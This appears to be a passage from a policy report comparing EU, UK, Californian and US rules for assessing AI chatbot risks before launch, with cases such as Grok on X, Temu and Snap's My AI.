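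Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and distinguished three variants of Grok. She concluded that Grok is either part of X's own service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it in either case. X could argue that Grok is a separate service, since people can also use it outside the platform. Vergnolle's conclusion is convincing for the variant that replies in threads, because users call it from a post on X and its pictures appear there. The same conclusion would be harder to defend for a stand-alone app that never posts to the platform.

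X said in January 2026 that it had zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, and that it had stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Its 2026 risk report, which may be later than the three Vergnolle read, does discuss AI. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) found that X acknowledges that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce. But X presents this mostly as a risk from pictures made elsewhere and posted on the platform.

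The Commission's investigation into Grok was still open when Vergnolle wrote about it on 3 December 2026. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that in July the Commission approved X's plan to correct violations of the DSA. That plan appears to be separate from the Grok case. Bellissens notes in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (2026) that the Commission can impose measures on X in the meantime, or accept commitments from X to fix the problems.

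The law sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. In an earlier case against the shopping platform Temu, the Commission took about 19 months from opening proceedings to imposing a fine, according to PPC Land's timeline. At the same pace, it would decide the Grok case in August 2027, more than a year and a half after the images spread.

### Foreseeable misuse in the EU's AI Act

The DSA applies to services, whereas the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, applies to AI systems and the models inside them. The AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that does not fit a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. For the example chatbot, this would include a parent asking about a rumour and another company's bot quoting the chatbot's guess. The definition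 is partly circular because it uses "reasonably foreseeable" without explaining it. It also leaves open whose foresight counts, a question Boyarskaya and colleagues had raised about AI harms in general.

The term "foreseeable misuse" matters most for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, because their providers must include such misuse in their risk management. A general public chatbot is not normally classed as high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so many published guides to the AI Act now give the wrong dates.

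| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on certain systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
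| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The ban that starts on 2 December 2026 is the part most relevant to a public chatbot, because it can apply to a product that nobody designed to make such images. A provider breaks the ban by releasing a system that meets two conditions. First, the images must be a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical changes. Second, the system must lack safeguards that are reasonable and adequate given reasonably foreseeable misuse. Fines for banned practices can reach 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher.

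Suppose the developer adds image editing to the example chatbot. A tester uploads a photograph of a clothed adult and asks in plain words for a nude version 100 times. The chatbot produces one 30 times. Because the outcome is reproducible, the developer cannot lawfully release the feature in the EU until it has adequate safeguards. According to the regulation's introduction, these can include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse, and they should account for foreseeable attempts to get round them. Testing only plain requests would therefore not be enough. The rule does not require a written assessment, but a developer without test records would struggle to show that its safeguards worked.

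Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed this ban when it could have enforced the DSA more vigorously. But Article 34 of the DSA covers only services with at least 45 million users, while the ban also covers a nudification app with a few thousand.

A chatbot can fall under both the DSA and the AI Act. For AI systems that are very large platforms or search engines, or are built into them, the 2026 regulation makes the DSA risk assessment the starting point for regulators. The AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising AI, can still investigate and punish breaches of the AI Act. Leaving a system out of the DSA assessment is therefore more serious, because regulators examining that system would start with a document that doesn't cover it.

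### Risk scenarios and model reports

The AI Act also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which they can do by following the voluntary code of practice. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) does not apply to providers of AI systems, so it does not cover a developer who builds a chatbot on another company's model.

The code names four systemic risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for other large-scale risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk, they write scenarios, use them to decide what to test and measure, and compare the results with criteria for acceptable risk that they set in advance.

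The results go into a model report. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, says that signatories must give this report to the AI Office before placing the model on the market. The report describes the model, the risk analysis and the safeguards, and gives the provider's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The provider must also state the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. These conditions are similar to the condition for withdrawal in the example chatbot's risk register, but the provider writes them for a whole model.

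The public may see only a summary. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A provider that doesn't sign the code must still meet the legal duties and show in some other way that it does. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

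Such a report could easily omit the vaccine campaign. The code's category of harmful manipulation, like Google's threshold, mainly covers models that influence people. The model's supplier also may not know that the chatbot's developer trains on ratings.

### Companion chatbots in California

California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, became law in September 2026. It applies to companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing social relationship with the user. From 1 July 2027, an operator must carry out and document a comprehensive risk assessment before making a new or substantially modified companion chatbot available in the state. According to the official summary of the enacted bill, published by CalMatters (2026), the assessment concerns the chatbot's design, configuration and operation with respect to minors. It must include a summary of the results of any evaluation of each harm the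 law covers.

Independent auditors then check whether the operator has followed the law. The lead auditor signs the report under penalty of perjury. The state's attorney general can obtain the report if there is cause, but must keep it confidential. Certain public prosecutors can sue the operator, and a child who suffers actual harm because of a violation, or a parent acting for that child, can also sue.

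Summaries of earlier drafts can mislead planners because legislators changed the bill considerably. Several drafts required a new assessment every year and required auditors to send every report to the attorney general, who would have published an annual report starting in 2028. Children could also have sought punitive damages, which are extra money meant to punish the company. The summary of the enacted bill contains none of these provisions. The final version suits launch planning better because it ties the assessment to a release instead of requiring one every year, but it will give outsiders much less information.

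The law probably doesn't cover the example chatbot, which gives single public replies and has no lasting relationship with anyone. This could change if the developer let it remember users and message them privately. A planner should recheck the legal category whenever the product gains a feature, just as they would repeat the STPA analysis after a change.

### Snap's My AI and the British debate

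British and EU data protection law require a written assessment before an organisation uses personal data in a way likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The rule does not depend on the number of users.

Snap added a chatbot called My AI to Snapchat in early 2023, first for paying subscribers and then for everyone. In October 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data regulator, announced its provisional view that Snap had failed to assess the privacy risks adequately before launch, particularly for users aged 13 to 17. A final order could have forced Snap to stop offering My AI in Britain until it produced an adequate assessment.

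Snap revised its assessment, and in May 2024 the ICO closed the case without an order or a fine. The regulator said Snap had reviewed the risks more thoroughly and put suitable safeguards in place, and it warned other companies to assess the risks before releasing such products. The case shows that a regulator can make a company improve a poor assessment. But My AI remained available throughout, so people in Britain kept using it for about seven months after the ICO provisionally found the original assessment inadequate.

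Britain's Online Safety Act adds a duty similar to the critical-impact rule in Article 34. Services it covers must reassess the risk of illegal content before making a significant change to their design or operation. In January 2026 the media regulator Ofcom opened its own investigation into X over Grok, partly to determine whether X had made this assessment. However, a chatbot that only talked privately to one user, without searching the web or producing pornography, could fall outside the Act. The government promised in February 2026 to close this gap.

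Creating child sexual abuse images is a crime in Britain, even with AI, so a developer who tested whether a model could produce them risked breaking the law. In November 2025 the government proposed letting authorised organisations, including AI developers and child-protection bodies, run such tests before release. Parliament considered the plan in 2026 as part of a wider crime bill. The children's charity NSPCC welcomed the plan but argued that testing should be compulsory.

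The charity's objection is strong, because permission helps only developers who already want to test. The government still had to remove the legal obstacle, since it could hardly require a test that was a crime. The EU's 2026 regulation dealt with the same problem by stating that the ban does not prevent legitimate red teaming where national law allows it.

### The White House accord

In September 2026 six American companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), so the accord is not limited to systems more capable than people. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed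 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The accord's main addition to launch planning is the outside auditor. OpenAI and Anthropic already let outside assessors examine their work, but the accord extends this to companies that have done less of it. Unlike the public, an auditor with access to internal records could check whether a company wrote down testers' objections before a launch.

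The value of these audits depends on the standards. The companies have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due, so some may sign contracts before anyone knows what the auditors should check. The deadlines are also fixed dates, so they do not require an audit before any particular release. The voluntary accord sets no fine for a company that breaks its promise, although American consumer law can apply if the company misleads the public about its practices.

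### How the rules compare

| Rule | Who it covers | Which harms | Who sees the document | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 34 | Platforms and search engines with 45 million monthly users in the EU | Illegal content and harm to rights, elections, security, health, minors and well-being | The Commission, then the public in an edited version | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act, with its code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Large-scale harms such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | The AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
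| California's SB 1119 | Operators of companion chatbots | Listed harms to minors | Auditors, and the attorney general can obtain the audit report | Lawsuits by prosecutors and by children who suffer harm |
| British data protection law | Organisations whose use of personal data is likely to be high-risk | Harm to people from the use of their data | The company, and the ICO if it asks | Up to 2% of worldwide turnover or £8.7 million |
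| White House accord | Six companies | Depends on standards due in January 2027 | Outside auditors | None in the accord itself |

Suppose the example chatbot has 30 million users in the EU, runs on another company's model, and does not make images or form relationships with users. Its developer would not have to write an Article 34 assessment, a model report or a Californian child-safety assessment. If the host platform has more than 45 million users in the EU, the platform's operator, rather than the developer, might have to assess the chatbot as one of the platform's features.

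The developer would still probably need a data protection assessment. It should cover the false accusation against the schoolteacher, because the accusation uses the teacher's personal data. The assessment would be poorly suited to identifying the harm from the vaccine campaign. The ratings may also be personal data, but the campaign harms parents who read a vague answer, and that harm has little to do with how the chatbot used their data.

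### Cost, box-ticking and scope

Companies object that written assessments cost too much, particularly if each update needs a new one. In the trial on an image generator, six hazard analyses took one researcher 60 to 72 hours. Repeating 70 hours of work for an update every two weeks would take 1,820 hours a year, about one full-time job. A company with 45 million users can easily spare one employee, but a five-person start-up would need a fifth of its staff. Outside audits would cost even more.

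However, the DSA exempts small services from these duties, and the Californian law applies only to new or substantially modified chatbots. A developer can also reuse most of an old assessment and revise only what an update affects. It is harder to decide which changes count as substantial. Staff will copy old text to get through the forms if the threshold is too low, but if it is too high, an update like GPT-4o's will go unassessed because it looked routine.

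Critics also worry that companies will produce long reports that change nothing. Scott and Jahangir caution that the DSA reports do not address whether companies keep people safe online. X's "low risk" rating for child sexual abuse material supports this criticism, since a company can complete every section of a report and still reach a reassuring conclusion that events contradict.

Regulators have begun to reject poor risk assessments. In May 2026 the European Commission fined Temu €200 million, in part because its assessment relied on general information about online shopping instead of examining Temu's own service. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a post for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, also describes preliminary findings in which the Commission called Meta's assessment of the risks to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary".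 Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, reports on a preliminary finding against TikTok in November. The Commission considered TikTok's assessment inadequate because of how its feed can repeatedly recommend harmful videos on subjects such as sadness or body image.

Auditors can reject assessments too. Pornhub argued that checking every visitor's age would push people to less safe sites and threaten their privacy. According to Scott and Jahangir, its auditor rejected this reasoning and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. The repeated failure also shows that an audit achieves little if the company would rather accept the bad rating.

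These cases make it riskier to submit a generic report, but they all came after the services were in use. Regulators could prevent more harm by approving each launch in advance, as they do with medicines. They would then need enough staff to judge frequent updates within days, and a developer might have to wait for approval to fix a dangerous fault. A narrower rule would require the report before launch and let regulators halt a release if no report arrived. Regulators could apply it quickly because they would not have to judge the report's quality first.

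Gaps in scope are partly deliberate. Legislators set the threshold of 45 million users to spare smaller companies, and California chose to focus on children. Other gaps arise when a company that the law clearly covers leaves out one of its own features, as Vergnolle found X had done with Grok. Vergnolle wants the Commission to define related systems clearly and to stop platforms from excluding integrated services at will. The Commission could also require each platform to list every AI feature that can read or write posts on it, and to give a reason for each one it does not assess. A regulator could then spot an omission like Grok by comparing the list with the platform.
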